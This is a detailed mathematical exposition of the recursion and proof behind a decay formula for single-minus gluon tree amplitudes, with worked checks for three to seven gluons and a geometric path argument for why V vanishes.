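Here s is +1 if all the a's are positive, −1 if all are negative, and 0 otherwise. Guevara and colleagues first state the result as a long sum of products of signs, but their proof produces the short form, which is much easier to use.

The paper's proof treats each b as an energy and takes a Fourier transform, which turns the factors 1/(b + iε) into step functions of time that are 0 before a certain moment and 1 after it. The sum then becomes the derivative of one product of step functions, integrated over an auxiliary variable γ from −∞ to ∞, so only the end points contribute. The product is 1 at γ = +∞ if all the a's are positive, and 1 at γ = −∞ if all are negative, which gives the two nonzero values of s.

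A product of delta functions and poles may have no definite value, as with δ(x)/x. The identity avoids this problem because its i-th term omits b_i. The remaining b's are independent on the delta function's support, so each factor depends on a different variable. This fails only if some a_i is zero. For gluons, an a_i is zero exactly when a square bracket or a sum of square brackets vanishes, so the method gives no value on the walls between chambers.

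### The contact term and the functions V and V̄

With the iε restored, the natural candidate for the current is the open Parke-Taylor factor

PT(1…m) = Π_k 1/(z_k,k+1 + iε sg_k,k+1),

where k runs from 1 to m − 1. It solves the recursion away from the half-collinear regime. The master identity gives the amount by which it fails inside that regime. Apply the identity with N = m and take

- b_r = z_r,r+1 [r, r+1] for r < m, and b_m = P²;
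- a_m = [12][23] ⋯ [m−1, m], the product of all the neighbouring brackets;
- a_r = −[1…r, r+1…m] times the same product without [r, r+1], for r < m.

The last term on the left is then PT(1…m). The other terms add up to minus the right-hand side of the recursion, with PT in place of F.

There is a catch, which the paper passes over. For these values, the combination a_1 b_1 + … + a_m b_m is zero for all momenta, by the formula for P² given above. The delta function on the left of the master identity then has argument zero and is infinite. The remedy is to treat b_m as an independent variable at first, factor the same delta function out of both sides, and only then set b_m equal to P². Factoring it out of the right-hand side produces |a_m|, which cancels the factors that appear when each δ(z_r,r+1 [r, r+1]) becomes δ(z_r,r+1). The result agrees with the paper's:

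PT(1…m) − δ(1…m) V(1, …, m) = 1/(P² + iε) × Σ_j [1…j, j+1…m] PT(1…j) PT(j+1…m).

In this equation δ(1…m) is short for i^(1−m) δ(z_12) δ(z_23) ⋯ δ(z_m−1,m), which confines the extra term to the half-collinear regime. Physicists call such a term a contact term. Its coefficient is

V(1, …, m) = Π_k sg_k,k+1 Θ(−[1…k, k+1…m] / [k, k+1]),

where k again runs from 1 to m − 1 and the step function Θ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. For a single entry, V = 1. The function V̄ has the same definition without the minus sign inside Θ.

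V and V̄ depend on the signs of two brackets at each gap in the list: the bracket of the two adjacent entries, and the bracket of everything to the left of the gap with everything to the right. V is nonzero only if the two brackets have opposite signs at every gap, and V̄ only if they have the same sign at every gap. When nonzero, each function equals the product of the signs of the brackets of adjacent entries. A list of two entries has only one gap, and the two brackets there are identical, so V(1, 2) = 0 and V̄(1, 2) = sg_12.

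For an example with three entries, if the gluons have frequencies 1, −1, 1 and slopes 0, 2, 3, then [12] = 2, [13] = −3 and [23] = 1. At the first gap, [12] = 2 and [1, 23] = −1. At the second, [23] = 1 and [12, 3] = −2. The signs are opposite at both gaps, so V = 1 and V̄ = 0. If the middle frequency is +1 instead, the brackets become [12] = −2, [13] = −3 and [23] = −1, while [1, 23] = −5 and [12, 3] = −4. The signs agree at both gaps, so V = 0 and V̄ = (−1)(−1) = 1. Positive frequencies always make V vanish for two or more entries, which is why the recursion will collapse in R1.

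### Preamplitudes and the full current

Because of the contact term, PT is not exactly the current. The correction is simple for three gluons, where F(123) = PT(123) − δ(123) V(1, 2, 3), but in longer currents it enters other terms and produces further corrections. Guevara and colleagues track these with a trial solution.

Cut the list 1, …, m into consecutive blocks S_1, …, S_A, and let K_a be the sum of the λ̃_i in block S_a. Within each block, delta functions set all the z's equal, so the block's momentum has zero square and the block behaves like one gluon with spinor K_a. Between blocks there are ordinary propagators. The trial solution adds up all the possibilities:

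F(1…m) = Σ PT(K_1…K_A) × Ā(S_1) δ(S_1) × ⋯ × Ā(S_A) δ(S_A),

where the sum covers every way of cutting the list, from one block up to m. The unknown number Ā(S), which the paper calls a preamplitude, says how strongly the gluons in S stick together. For a single gluon, Ā = 1.

To find the rest, put this expression into the right-hand side of the recursion. Consider all the terms with the same blocks, when there are at least two. They differ only in which gap between blocks the recursion uses to separate left from right. The sum over those gaps is the right-hand side of the contact identity, with blocks in place of gluons, so it equals PT − δV. The PT parts reproduce every term of the trial solution that has two or more blocks. What remains is the term in which all m gluons form one block, and the contact parts supply it provided that

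Ā(1…m) = −Σ V(K_1, …, K_A) Ā(S_1) ⋯ Ā(S_A).

This equation determines all the preamplitudes, starting from the shortest. V vanishes for two entries, so only cuts into three or more blocks contribute to the sum, and the preamplitude of any two gluons is zero. The first nontrivial preamplitude is Ā(123) = −V(1, 2, 3), which agrees with the correction to the three-gluon current.

This step multiplies many distributions, but it is safe for a reason similar to the one for the master identity. The delta functions in a block involve differences of z within that block, and the PT factor involves differences between blocks, so no difference appears in both.

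### From the current to the amplitude

The on-shell limit contains the most delicate point in the derivation. Conservation of momentum with gluon n on-shell requires P² = 0, so the momentum delta function that multiplies the amplitude includes a factor δ(P²). Removing the last propagator means multiplying by P². Together with the propagator itself, this gives

P² × 1/(P² + iε) × δ(P²).

If P² goes to zero first, the product is zero. If ε goes to zero first, P² cancels the propagator and δ(P²) remains. Taking ε to zero first is correct, because the standard procedure, LSZ reduction, removes the outer propagator before putting the leg on-shell. The three-gluon amplitude confirms this, since it would also vanish if P² went to zero first.

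What remains after this step is the sum over gaps from the contact identity without its factor 1/(P² + iε), multiplied by δ(P²). Call the sum X. Guevara and colleagues say only that the master identity evaluates it. One way to do this starts from the paper's normalisation of the delta function, which implies

δ(P²) = i × [1/(P² + iε) − 1/(P² − iε)].

The contact identity says that X/(P² + iε) = PT − δV. Reversing the sign of ε in the last propagator only, and applying the master identity again, reverses the sign of a_m relative to the other a's. This replaces V with V̄:

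X/(P² − iε) = PT − δV̄.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes PT, and

X δ(P²) = −i δ(K_1…K_A) × (V − V̄).

So the amplitude measures the difference between two ways of treating one propagator. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* calls the analogous functions for gravity "retarded" and "advanced", the usual terms for waves that follow and precede their source, respectively.

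Now collect the factors of i. The last equation contributes −i, and the paper's definition of the amplitude in terms of the current contributes another −i, which together make −1. The delta functions between the blocks contribute i^(1−A) and those within the blocks contribute i^(A−n+1), which multiply to i^(2−n). This is the factor that the definition of the stripped amplitude removes. The minus sign stays, and the result is the paper's recursion (21):

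A_1...n = −Σ [V(K_1, …, K_A) − V̄(K_1, …, K_A)] Ā(S_1) ⋯ Ā(S_A).

With gluon 1 as the minus gluon, the sum covers every way of cutting the list 2, …, n into consecutive blocks. The paper includes the case of a single block, but V and V̄ are both 1 there and cancel, so the sum effectively starts with two blocks.

The case n = 3 tests the sign in front of V̄. The list 2, 3 has one relevant cut, with V = 0 and V̄ = sg_23, so A_123 = sg_23. Momentum conservation makes [23] equal to [12], so this matches the known answer, sg_12. This case doesn't test the sign in front of V, because V doesn't contribute until n = 4. In R1, V never contributes, so a wrong sign in front of it would make the general solution wrong but leave the decay formula correct.

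### Which gluon goes off-shell

Guevara and colleagues number the minus gluon in two ways. In the appendix that contains the derivation, it is gluon n, and the recursion splits 1, …, n−1. In the main text, it is gluon 1, and the recursion splits 2, …, n. They say the final formula doesn't depend on the choice.

The switch can mislead a reader who follows the proof of the decay formula. That proof rewrites A_1...n as A_2...n1 and then splits the list 2, …, n, following the appendix's rule of leaving out the last label. The main text's rule leaves out the first label, so applying it to A_2...n1 would mean splitting 3, …, n, 1. This list contains the incoming gluon, whose frequency is negative in R1, and V need not vanish for it.

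We can avoid this mistake by keeping gluon 1 as the off-shell minus gluon throughout and writing the cyclic order as 2, 3, …, n, 1. Since a cyclic order can start at any gluon, this only relabels the appendix's derivation, and the proof needs no other change.

The claim that any gluon could be the minus gluon is stronger. It requires the recursion to give the same number for the list 1, …, n−1 as for the list 2, …, n, even though the two sums contain different brackets. For four gluons the numbers agree because raising every label by one, with 4 becoming 1, swaps the two terms of A_1234. For larger n, the claim depends on the unpublished cyclicity check of the general solution.

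## Running the recursion for three to six gluons

Recursion (21) is short enough to work by hand for small n because most ways of cutting the list 2, …, n into blocks contribute nothing. The uncut list drops out, and so does any cut with a block of two gluons, because the preamplitude of such a block is zero. That leaves 1 of the 4 ways for n = 4, 3 of 8 for n = 5, and 6 of 16 for n = 6.

The step functions in V and V̄ are awkward to multiply out, but they are easy to remove. Take one gap in a list. Let a be the bracket of the two entries next to the gap, and b the bracket of everything on its left with everything on its right. Since Θ(x) = ½(1 + sg x), the gap contributes

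½(sg a − sg b) to V and ½(sg a + sg b) to V̄.

### Three and four gluons

For n = 3 the only surviving cut is 2 | 3, which has already given A_123 = sg_12.

For n = 4 the list is 2, 3, 4. The cuts 23 | 4 and 2 | 34 each contain a block of two, so only 2 | 3 | 4 survives, and

A_1234 = V̄(2, 3, 4) − V(2, 3, 4).

At the first gap, a = [23] and b = [2, 34]. Momentum conservation lets us replace λ̃_3 + λ̃_4 with −λ̃_1 − λ̃_2, and [22] is zero, so [2, 34] = −[21] = [12]. At the second gap, a = [34] and b = [23, 4], which equals [41] by the same argument. The two functions are therefore

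V̄(2, 3, 4) = ¼ (sg_23 + sg_12)(sg_34 + sg_41)

V(2, 3, 4) = ¼ (sg_23 − sg_12)(sg_34 − sg_41).

Multiplied out, each has four terms. The terms sg_23 sg_34 and sg_12 sg_41 have the same sign in both and cancel in the difference. The terms sg_23 sg_41 and sg_12 sg_34 have opposite signs and double:

A_1234 = ¼ (2 sg_23 sg_41 + 2 sg_12 sg_34) = ½ (sg_23 sg_41 + sg_12 sg_34).

This is the four-gluon amplitude that Guevara and colleagues give, and it holds throughout the half-collinear regime. For n = 4, the decay formula reduces to V̄(2, 3, 4) alone because [1, 23] = [41]. The two expressions therefore agree exactly where V(2, 3, 4) is zero.

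There are 16 ways to assign signs to [12], [23], [34] and [41], and V is nonzero for four of them, those with sg_12 ≠ sg_23 and sg_34 ≠ sg_41. None of the four can occur in R1, where each sign compares two of the slopes z̃_i. Two of them would require z̃_1 < z̃_2 < z̃_3 < z̃_4 < z̃_1 or the reverse, which is a contradiction. The other two would require z̃_2, z̃_3 and z̃_4 to be all above z̃_1 or all below it, which is impossible because z̃_1 is their weighted average. V is therefore zero in every chamber of R1, which settles the four-gluon case there.

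Three numerical points show the agreement. In each, gluons 2, 3 and 4 have frequency 1, so ω_1 = −3.

| z̃_2, z̃_3, z̃_4 | z̃_1 | [12], [23], [34], [41] | ½(sg_23 sg_41 + sg_12 sg_34) | Decay formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 5/3 | 4, 1, 2, 5 | ½(1 + 1) = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 4/3 | −1, −2, 3, 4 | ½(−1 − 1) = −1 | −1 × 1 = −1 |
| 3, 0, 1 | 4/3 | 5, 3, −1, 1 | ½(1 − 1) = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

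The zero arises differently in the two expressions. In the general result, two nonzero terms cancel. In the decay formula, one factor vanishes.

The expressions can disagree outside R1. In the example with V = 1 and V̄ = 0, gluons 2, 3 and 4 have frequencies 1, −1, 1 and slopes 0, 2, 3. Momentum conservation then requires ω_1 = −1 and z̃_1 = 1, and the four brackets are −1, 2, 1 and −2. The general result is ½(−1 − 1) = −1, while the decay formula gives 0.

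The formula does not cover this point, so this is not an error in it. However, in some frame gluon 4 is the only one with negative frequency, so the formula should hold with gluon 4 in the role of gluon 1. Relabelled for the order 4, 1, 2, 3, it becomes ¼(sg_12 + sg_41)(sg_23 + sg_34) = ¼ × (−2) × 2 = −1, as required.

### Five gluons

With five gluons, preamplitudes contribute for the first time. The surviving cuts are 2 | 3 | 4 | 5, 234 | 5 and 2 | 345. A block of three gluons has preamplitude −V, and for a list of two entries only V̄ is nonzero. Momentum conservation gives [234, 5] = [51] and [2, 345] = [12], so

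A_12345 = V̄(2, 3, 4, 5) − V(2, 3, 4, 5) − sg_51 V(2, 3, 4) − sg_12 V(3, 4, 5).

The difference V̄ − V now expands into four products of three signs, and each of the last two terms expands into four more. Every product has the coefficient ¼ or −¼. Of the twelve, sg_51 sg_23 sg_34 and sg_12 sg_34 sg_45 each appear twice with opposite signs and cancel. Eight are left, grouped here by a common sign:

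A_12345 = ¼ [ sg_51 (sg_23 sg_23,4 + sg_2,34 sg_34 − sg_2,34 sg_23,4)

+ sg_12 (sg_34 sg_34,5 + sg_3,45 sg_45 − sg_3,45 sg_34,5)

+ sg_1,23 (sg_23 sg_45 + sg_12 sg_51) ].

Guevara and colleagues print a slightly different set of eight terms, which comes from the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with gluon 5 off-shell, as in their appendix. Lowering each label in the terms above by one, with 1 becoming 5, gives their version.

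The two versions are equal, and the proof for five gluons is short. Momentum conservation gives [3, 45] = [12, 3] and [34, 5] = [12, 34], after which six of the eight terms are the same in both. The remaining pairs are

sg_12 sg_51 sg_1,23 − sg_12 sg_12,3 sg_12,34 above, and

sg_45 sg_51 sg_12,34 − sg_45 sg_1,23 sg_12,3 in the paper.

To compare them, use the Schouten identity, a relation among the brackets of any four two-component spinors. Here it takes the form

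[1, 23] [12, 34] = [12, 3] [51] + [12] [45].

If the left side and the first product on the right have the same sign, both pairs cancel to zero. If their signs differ, [12] [45] must have the same sign as the left side, which makes the two pairs equal. So for five gluons, cyclicity of the general solution follows from a few lines of algebra.

For a numerical test in R1, let gluons 2 to 5 have frequency 1 and slopes 1, 6, 3, 0. Then ω_1 = −4 and z̃_1 = 2.5. The brackets needed are

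- [12] = −6, [23] = −5, [34] = 3, [45] = 3 and [51] = 10;
- [1, 23] = 8, [2, 34] = −7, [23, 4] = 1, [3, 45] = 9 and [34, 5] = 9.

Six of the eight terms equal −1 and two equal +1. They add up to −4, so A_12345 = −1. The version with gluon 5 off-shell also gives six terms of −1 and two of +1.

The decay formula needs far fewer of these numbers. The slope rises from gluon 2 to gluon 3, and gluon 2 is below the overall average of 2.5, so the first factor is −1. The slope then falls from gluon 3 to gluon 4 and from gluon 4 to gluon 5, and the running averages (3.5 for gluons 2 and 3, and 10/3 for gluons 2 to 4) are both above 2.5. The other two factors are therefore +1, and the product of all three is −1.

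### The last factor of equation (37)

The product form for five gluons is equation (37) of the paper:

A_12345 = ⅛ (sg_12 + sg_23)(sg_34 + sg_1,23)(sg_45 + sg_51) in R1.

It follows from the recursion because V̄(2, 3, 4, 5) is the only term left once all the V functions vanish. The last sign is the same as sg_1,234 in the decay formula, since [1, 234] = [51].

At least one machine-read text version of the paper has sg_45 + sg_54 as the last factor instead. Since sg_54 = −sg_45, this factor is zero for all momenta, so the five-gluon amplitude would vanish throughout R1. This is wrong, because the general result is −1 at the numerical point above.

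The error almost certainly comes from the text conversion, not the paper. OpenAI's graviton transcript opens with the source text of the gluon paper, where the last factor is sg_45 + sg_51. The faulty version differs by one digit. The same conversion also garbles the six-gluon expression, turning part of it into a long repetition of one symbol. Anyone testing the formula on copied text should check this factor first, because the error would look like a failure of the decay formula at n = 5.

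### Six gluons

For n = 6, the six surviving cuts are

- 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6, with no larger block;
- 234 | 5 | 6, 2 | 345 | 6 and 2 | 3 | 456, with a block of three;
- 2345 | 6 and 2 | 3456, with a block of four.

The preamplitude of a block of four is again just −V, because every cut of it into three blocks contains a block of two. Expanding everything gives 48 products of signs: 8 from the first cut, 8 from each cut with a block of three, and 8 from each cut with a block of four. Eight pairs cancel, which leaves the 32 terms that Guevara and colleagues print. Each term is a product of four signs, and the sum has an overall factor of ⅛.

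Cuts with larger blocks supplied six of the eight terms in the five-gluon amplitude, and they supply most of the 32 terms in the six-gluon amplitude. In R1 these cuts vanish because each contains a factor of V. The V in the first cut also vanishes, which leaves V̄(2, 3, 4, 5, 6), the product form for six gluons. It is the first two factors of equation (37) multiplied by (sg_45 + sg_1,234) and (sg_56 + sg_61), with a prefactor of 1/16 instead of ⅛.

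This structure is hard to see in the expanded expressions because they contain only products of signs, with no V or V̄, and cancellations have already removed some of the terms that would make the factors visible. Guevara and colleagues mention the tools for the simplification (momentum conservation, spinor identities and the simpler signs of R1) but do not show the steps.

A point where the factors have mixed signs is a better test than one where they are all +1. Let gluons 2 to 6 have frequency 1 and slopes 6, 0, 10, 0, 9, so that ω_1 = −5 and z̃_1 = 5. The running averages of the slopes are 6, 3, 16/3 and 4, alternately above and below 5. The slopes fall and rise at the same steps as the averages.

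| Factor | Sign from neighbouring slopes | Sign from running average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½(sg_23 + sg_12) | + | + | +1 |
| ½(sg_34 + sg_1,23) | − | − | −1 |
| ½(sg_45 + sg_1,234) | + | + | +1 |
| ½(sg_56 + sg_61) | − | − | −1 |

The product is +1. Evaluating the long expression at this point requires the signs of 20 different brackets, none of which is zero. Of the 32 terms, 20 equal +1 and 12 equal −1, so they sum to 8, and the factor of ⅛ reduces this to 1.

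### What agreement up to six gluons can show

These comparisons test the step from the long expressions to the short ones. They would immediately reveal a wrong sign in one of the product forms, or a factor like sg_45 + sg_54. They also partly test the general result, since a mistake in copying one of the 32 terms would usually change the sum at one or more points.

Checks with three to six gluons can't test the guess for larger n, because GPT-5.2 Pro found the pattern "from these base cases", as OpenAI puts it. Evaluating the formula at a thousand points with n ≤ 6 would increase confidence in the algebra but not in the extrapolation.

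The four cases also contain less information than their length suggests. If the last sign of each product form is written as sg_1,2...n−1 instead of sg_n1, each case is the previous one with one more factor and one more ½. The four factors correspond to m = 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first involves no sums of brackets, so the guess is based on how the other three continue from it. The continuation looks natural, but a new kind of term could in principle appear at seven gluons, just as sums of brackets first appear in the general result at five.

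Seven gluons is the first case in which the guess could fail, and one point can be checked by hand. This example adds a gluon 7 with frequency 1 and slope 2 to the six-gluon example. The slopes of gluons 2 to 7 are then 6, 0, 10, 0, 9 and 2, with ω_1 = −6 and z̃_1 = 4.5. The five factors of the decay formula are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1, so the predicted amplitude is 1.

The rule about blocks of two leaves 11 of the 32 possibilities. Ten of these contain a preamplitude of three or more gluons, so they contribute only if some of those preamplitudes are nonzero. The list 2, …, 7 has ten runs of three or more neighbouring gluons. In every run, the slope of the first gluon is either above both the next slope and the average of all the later slopes in the run, or below both. In the run 2, 3, 4, for example, the first slope is 6, the next is 0 and the average of the later slopes is 5. The two brackets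 at the first gap therefore have the same sign, so V is zero for all ten runs.

The preamplitudes then vanish one after another, starting with those for runs of three gluons. Only the cut into single gluons is left, and it contributes V̄(2, …, 7). The signs match at all five gaps, so V̄(2, …, 7) is the product of the neighbouring signs, (+1)(−1)(+1)(−1)(+1) = 1.

The prediction is correct at this point, for an amplitude that was not among the base cases. But the calculation covers only one chamber of R1 for one value of n, and it succeeded because V vanished for every run of gluons. The decay formula requires V to vanish for all positive frequencies, all slopes and lists of any length.

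## Proving the formula for every number of gluons

The printed proof starts from recursion (21) and reaches the product form only in its last line, so it would lead to the decay formula even if nobody had guessed it. It is based on a proof that an internal OpenAI model found in a 12-hour run. OpenAI describes the recursion check as verifying that the formula solves the Berends-Giele recursion, which sounds more like substituting a guess into an equation.

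The proof has three steps. First, V vanishes in R1 for every list of two or more plus gluons. Second, all the preamplitudes therefore vanish except those of single gluons, which reduces the recursion to V̄(2, …, n). Third, a little algebra turns V̄ into the decay formula. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, where the paper omits an argument that can be made with a drawing.

### Partial sums as a path

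In a frame where only gluon 1 has negative frequency, we can draw λ̃_2, …, λ̃_n as a path of arrows laid end to end from the origin. The arrow for gluon i goes ω_i to the right and ω_i z̃_i up, so every step of the path moves to the right.

P_1 is the origin and P_m is the tip of gluon m's arrow, so P_m = λ̃_2 + … + λ̃_m. The path ends at P_n, which equals −λ̃_1 by momentum conservation. The straight line from P_1 to P_n is the chord, and gluon 1's arrow runs back along it to close the polygon. In a five-gluon example, gluons 2 to 5 each have frequency 1, and their slopes are 1, 6, 3 and 0. The path goes from the origin through (1, 1), (2, 7) and (3, 10) to (4, 10), and the chord has slope z̃_1 = 2.5.

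Each bracket in the recursion now corresponds to a triangle. If a block L of gluons leads from P_A to P_B, and the next block R leads from P_B to P_C, then [L, R] is twice the signed area of the triangle P_A P_B P_C, positive if the corners run clockwise and negative if they run counterclockwise. Brandhuber and colleagues use the same structure to prove a hidden symmetry of the amplitudes. They write each sign in the stripped amplitude in terms of three "dual momenta", which are the corners of this polygon in a more general notation.

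V and V̄ compare two triangles at the gap between gluons m and m + 1:

- [m, m+1] gives the turn at P_m. It is positive if the path turns clockwise there, so that the slope falls, and negative if the path turns counterclockwise.
- [2…m, m+1…n] gives the position of P_m. It is positive if P_m is above the chord and negative if P_m is below it.

The path bends toward the chord when it turns clockwise above the chord or counterclockwise below it. V̄ is nonzero only if the signs match at every gap, so the path must turn toward the chord at every interior vertex. V is nonzero only if the signs are opposite at every gap, so the path must turn away from the chord at every interior vertex.

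### Why V vanishes

No path that always moves to the right can turn away from its chord everywhere. It starts and ends on the chord, so if it ever rises above the chord, it has a highest vertex P_m, measured relative to the chord. Let s be the slope of the chord. The step into P_m can't bring the path closer to the chord, or the previous vertex would be higher, so z̃_m ≥ s. The step out can't take the path farther away, so z̃_{m+1} ≤ s. The slope therefore falls at P_m, so the path turns clockwise while above the chord.

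The two slopes can't both equal s, because [m, m+1] would then be zero and the configuration would be on a wall. So the path turns toward the chord at P_m, which means the factor of V at that gap is zero, and so is V. If the path never rises above the chord, the same argument applies to its lowest vertex. A path with two or more steps has at least one interior vertex, so one of the two cases always occurs. This proves that V = 0 for any number of plus gluons with positive frequencies, whatever their slopes.

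The argument needs the condition on the frequencies when it replaces slopes with turns. When every step moves right, a falling slope is the same as a clockwise turn. A step with negative frequency moves left, and the path can then head back toward the chord by turning the wrong way. This happens in the earlier example with V = 1, where gluons 2, 3 and 4 have frequencies 1, −1, 1 and slopes 0, 2, 3. The path goes from the origin to (1, 0), then back to (0, −2), and ends at (1, 1). Its farthest vertex from the chord is (0, −2), which lies below the chord. The path arrives there heading down and to the left and leaves heading up and to the right, back toward the chord. But it reverses by turning about 172° clockwise, and a clockwise turn below the chord counts as a turn away from it. The turn at (1, 0) is also clockwise and below the chord, so V is not zero.

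V can be nonzero when some frequencies are negative, but it can also be zero. This depends on whether all the arrows fit into one half of the plane, which is the frame-independent definition of R1.

Guevara and colleagues call the vanishing of V a causality condition. They compare it to the largest-time equation, a result in time-ordered perturbation theory whose proof also depends on one extreme vertex, the one with the latest time.

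### The weighted-variance identity

The proof in the paper uses algebra instead of a path. The identity it mentions is most likely this one, with m running from 2 to n − 1 on the left and i < j running over all pairs of plus gluons on the right:

Σ_m (z̃_m − z̃_m+1) [2…m, m+1…n] = Σ_i<j ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j)².

We prove it by expanding each bracket on the left into pairs. The pair i, j contributes ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j) at every gap between gluon i and gluon j. The slope differences at those gaps add up to z̃_i − z̃_j, which gives the second factor in (z̃_i − z̃_j)². The right-hand side is the weighted variance of the slopes times the square of the total frequency, hence the name.

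With positive frequencies, the right-hand side is positive unless all the slopes are equal. At least one term on the left must then be positive, so at some gap the slope difference has the same sign as the bracket next to it. Since ω_m ω_m+1 is positive, [m, m+1] also has that sign, and V vanishes. In the five-gluon example, the three terms on the left are (−5)(−6), 3 × 8 and 3 × 10, which add up to 84, as do the six squared differences on the right.

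The identity holds for any frequencies, but the conclusion about V can fail. In the example with V = 1, the left-hand side is (−2)(−1) + (−1)(−2) = 4 and the right-hand side is −4 + 9 − 1 = 4. Both terms on the left are positive, as before, but neighbouring frequencies have opposite signs, so each [m, m+1] has the opposite sign to the slope difference, and V is nonzero.

Both arguments prove the same result. The path argument also shows where V fails, but the identity is easier to extend to gravity. Gravitons have no colour order, so the lists become trees that connect the particles in every possible way. A list is a tree without side branches. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* proves the first step from a "tree weighted-variance identity", which it does not write out either. The same expansion works for trees because the slope differences along the branches between particles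 i and j still add up to z̃_i − z̃_j.

### How the recursion collapses

The recursion also contains V functions of blocks, such as V(K_1, K_2, K_3), where each K is the total spinor of several neighbouring gluons. Grouping gluons into blocks deletes some vertices from the path and joins the rest with straight lines. The simplified path still moves right at every step, because a block's frequency is the sum of its members' frequencies, which are all positive. The block's slope is a weighted average of their slopes. The argument for single gluons therefore applies to blocks, and also to any shorter run of neighbouring gluons, which is a piece of the path with its own chord.

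Every term in the equation for the preamplitude of two or more gluons contains a V with two or more entries, so every term is zero. All these preamplitudes therefore vanish at once, and the proof doesn't need to work upward from short runs to long ones, as the seven-gluon example did.

In recursion (21), any cut with a block of two or more gluons therefore contains a vanishing preamplitude. The list 2, …, n has 2^(n−2) cuts, and only the one into single gluons survives. For ten gluons, this leaves 1 cut out of 256. The surviving cut contributes V̄(2, …, n) − V(2, …, n), and the second term is zero, so

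A_1...n = V̄(2, …, n).

V̄ can be nonzero for blocks. For the cut 234 | 5, it equals sg_51, which is never zero away from the walls. This term drops out only because Ā(234) = 0, so the collapse depends on showing that V vanishes for shorter runs as well as for the full list 2, …, n.

### From V̄ to the decay formula

Writing its step functions as signs, as in the four-gluon calculation, turns V̄(2, …, n) into a product with one factor for each gap. The factor at the gap between gluons m and m + 1 is half the sum of sg_m,m+1 and the sign of [2…m, m+1…n]. Momentum conservation replaces the sum λ̃_m+1 + … + λ̃_n with −λ̃_1 − (λ̃_2 + … + λ̃_m). The bracket of a spinor with itself is zero, so

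[2…m, m+1…n] = −[2…m, 1] = [1, 2…m].

Each factor is therefore ½(sg_m,m+1 + sg_1,2...m). There are n − 2 factors, so the halves multiply to 2^(2−n), and the result is the decay formula.

This last step doesn't use R1. V̄(2, …, n) equals the product of signs throughout the half-collinear regime, except on the walls. R1 is needed only to remove all the other terms from the recursion.

The corresponding step is much harder for gravitons. Their V̄ is a sum over trees, and each factor depends on the shape of the whole tree. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* therefore adds the condition that exactly one outgoing slope is above the average, and evaluates the sum using a theorem about directed graphs. Gluons need no extra condition because a fixed order leaves a single chain, whose factors multiply.

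### Reading the formula from the path

The decay formula is nonzero only if the path turns toward its chord at every interior vertex, bending down at vertices above the chord and up at vertices below it. Each vertex above the chord contributes a factor of +1 and each vertex below it a factor of −1, so a nonzero amplitude is +1 if the number of vertices below the chord is even and −1 if it is odd.

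The five-gluon example has one vertex below the chord:

| Vertex | Height of chord there | Position | Turn | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_2 = (1, 1) | 2.5 | below | up, toward the chord | −1 |
| P_3 = (2, 7) | 5 | above | down, toward the chord | +1 |
| P_4 = (3, 10) | 7.5 | above | down, toward the chord | +1 |

The amplitude is −1, in agreement with the eight-term expression.

Changing the order of the plus gluons rearranges the steps but doesn't move the chord. If the slopes come in the order 1, 0, 6, 3, the path goes through (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 7), which are all below the chord. The path turns down, away from the chord, at the first and third of these vertices, so the amplitude is zero. Of the 24 possible orders of the four slopes, six give an amplitude of +1, six give −1, and the other 12 give zero.

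The picture also proves the reflection property, though the paper reports only the result. Reversing the order of the gluons rotates the path half a turn about the midpoint of the chord and reverses the direction of travel. Every vertex changes sides and every clockwise turn becomes counterclockwise, so a turn toward the chord is still toward the chord. Each of the n − 2 factors changes sign, which multiplies the amplitude by (−1)^n, as the reflection property requires.

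Another consequence is that most of the walls disappear in R1. The general solution depends on the orientation of every triangle formed by three of the polygon's n corners. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 of these triangles, which is 10 for five gluons and 20 for six. For n ≥ 4, the decay formula uses only 2(n − 2) of them, which is 6 for five gluons and 8 for six. These are the triangles with three consecutive corners along the path, which give the turns, and the triangles with the chord as one side.

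In a five-gluon example where gluons 2 to 5 have frequency 1 and slopes 6, 0, 11 and 2, the amplitude is −1. Raising gluon 4's slope, z̃_4, from 11 to 13 changes the sign of [2, 34], because the average slope of gluons 3 and 4 rises from 5.5 to 6.5 and passes z̃_2 = 6. This bracket appears in the eight-term expression, but none of the six brackets in the decay formula changes sign, and the amplitude stays at −1.

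### Where the proof uses cyclicity

Guevara and colleagues invoke cyclicity in the second step to rewrite A_1...n as A_2...n1 before splitting the list 2, …, n. They don't prove cyclicity there, but the step doesn't depend on it, because gluon 1 is off-shell throughout and the rewriting is therefore only the relabelling described earlier.

Extending the formula beyond R1, however, requires the recursion to give the same integer whichever gluon is off-shell. For example, suppose gluon 3 is the only one with negative frequency. Gluon 1 still has minus helicity and gluon 3 plus helicity, so we can apply the decay formula with gluon 3 in the role of gluon 1 only if the stripped amplitude doesn't depend on which of them has minus helicity. So far, only the four- and five-gluon calculations above have shown this.

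Brandhuber and colleagues give a reason to expect the stripped amplitude to be the same for every choice of minus gluon, at every n. They embed the gluons in a supersymmetric theory, which adds partner particles without changing the gluons' own tree amplitudes. In the half-collinear regime, the amplitude for one choice of minus gluon then determines the amplitudes for all the others. In the frame used here, they all have the same stripped amplitude. The argument relies on the assumption that supersymmetry applies to the delta-function terms as it does to ordinary amplitudes.

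### What equality for every n covers

If recursion (21) is correct, the decay formula exactly equals the tree-level stripped amplitude for every n ≥ 3 in every chamber of R1. Any mistake in the derivation of recursion (21) that affects V̄ would carry over to this result.

The proof does not cover the rest of the half-collinear regime, and how much this leaves out depends on the number of gluons. With four gluons, relabelling covers everything except special alignments. The four arrows, placed end to end in order of direction, form a convex quadrilateral. The direction changes by some angle at each corner, and the four angles add up to 360°. A gluon can be the decaying one if the angles at the two ends of its side add up to more than 180°. Apart from the special alignments, this is true of exactly one side in each opposite pair, so every configuration belongs to two of the four possible decay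 regions.

With five gluons, some configurations belong to none of these regions. If the five arrows have equal length and their directions are 72° apart, any four of them surround the origin, so no gluon can be the decaying one. When the colour order follows the directions, the arrows trace a regular pentagon. All the triangles then have the same orientation, so V vanishes even though the configuration is outside R1. The decay formula still happens to give the right value, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether the arrows trace the pentagon clockwise or anticlockwise.

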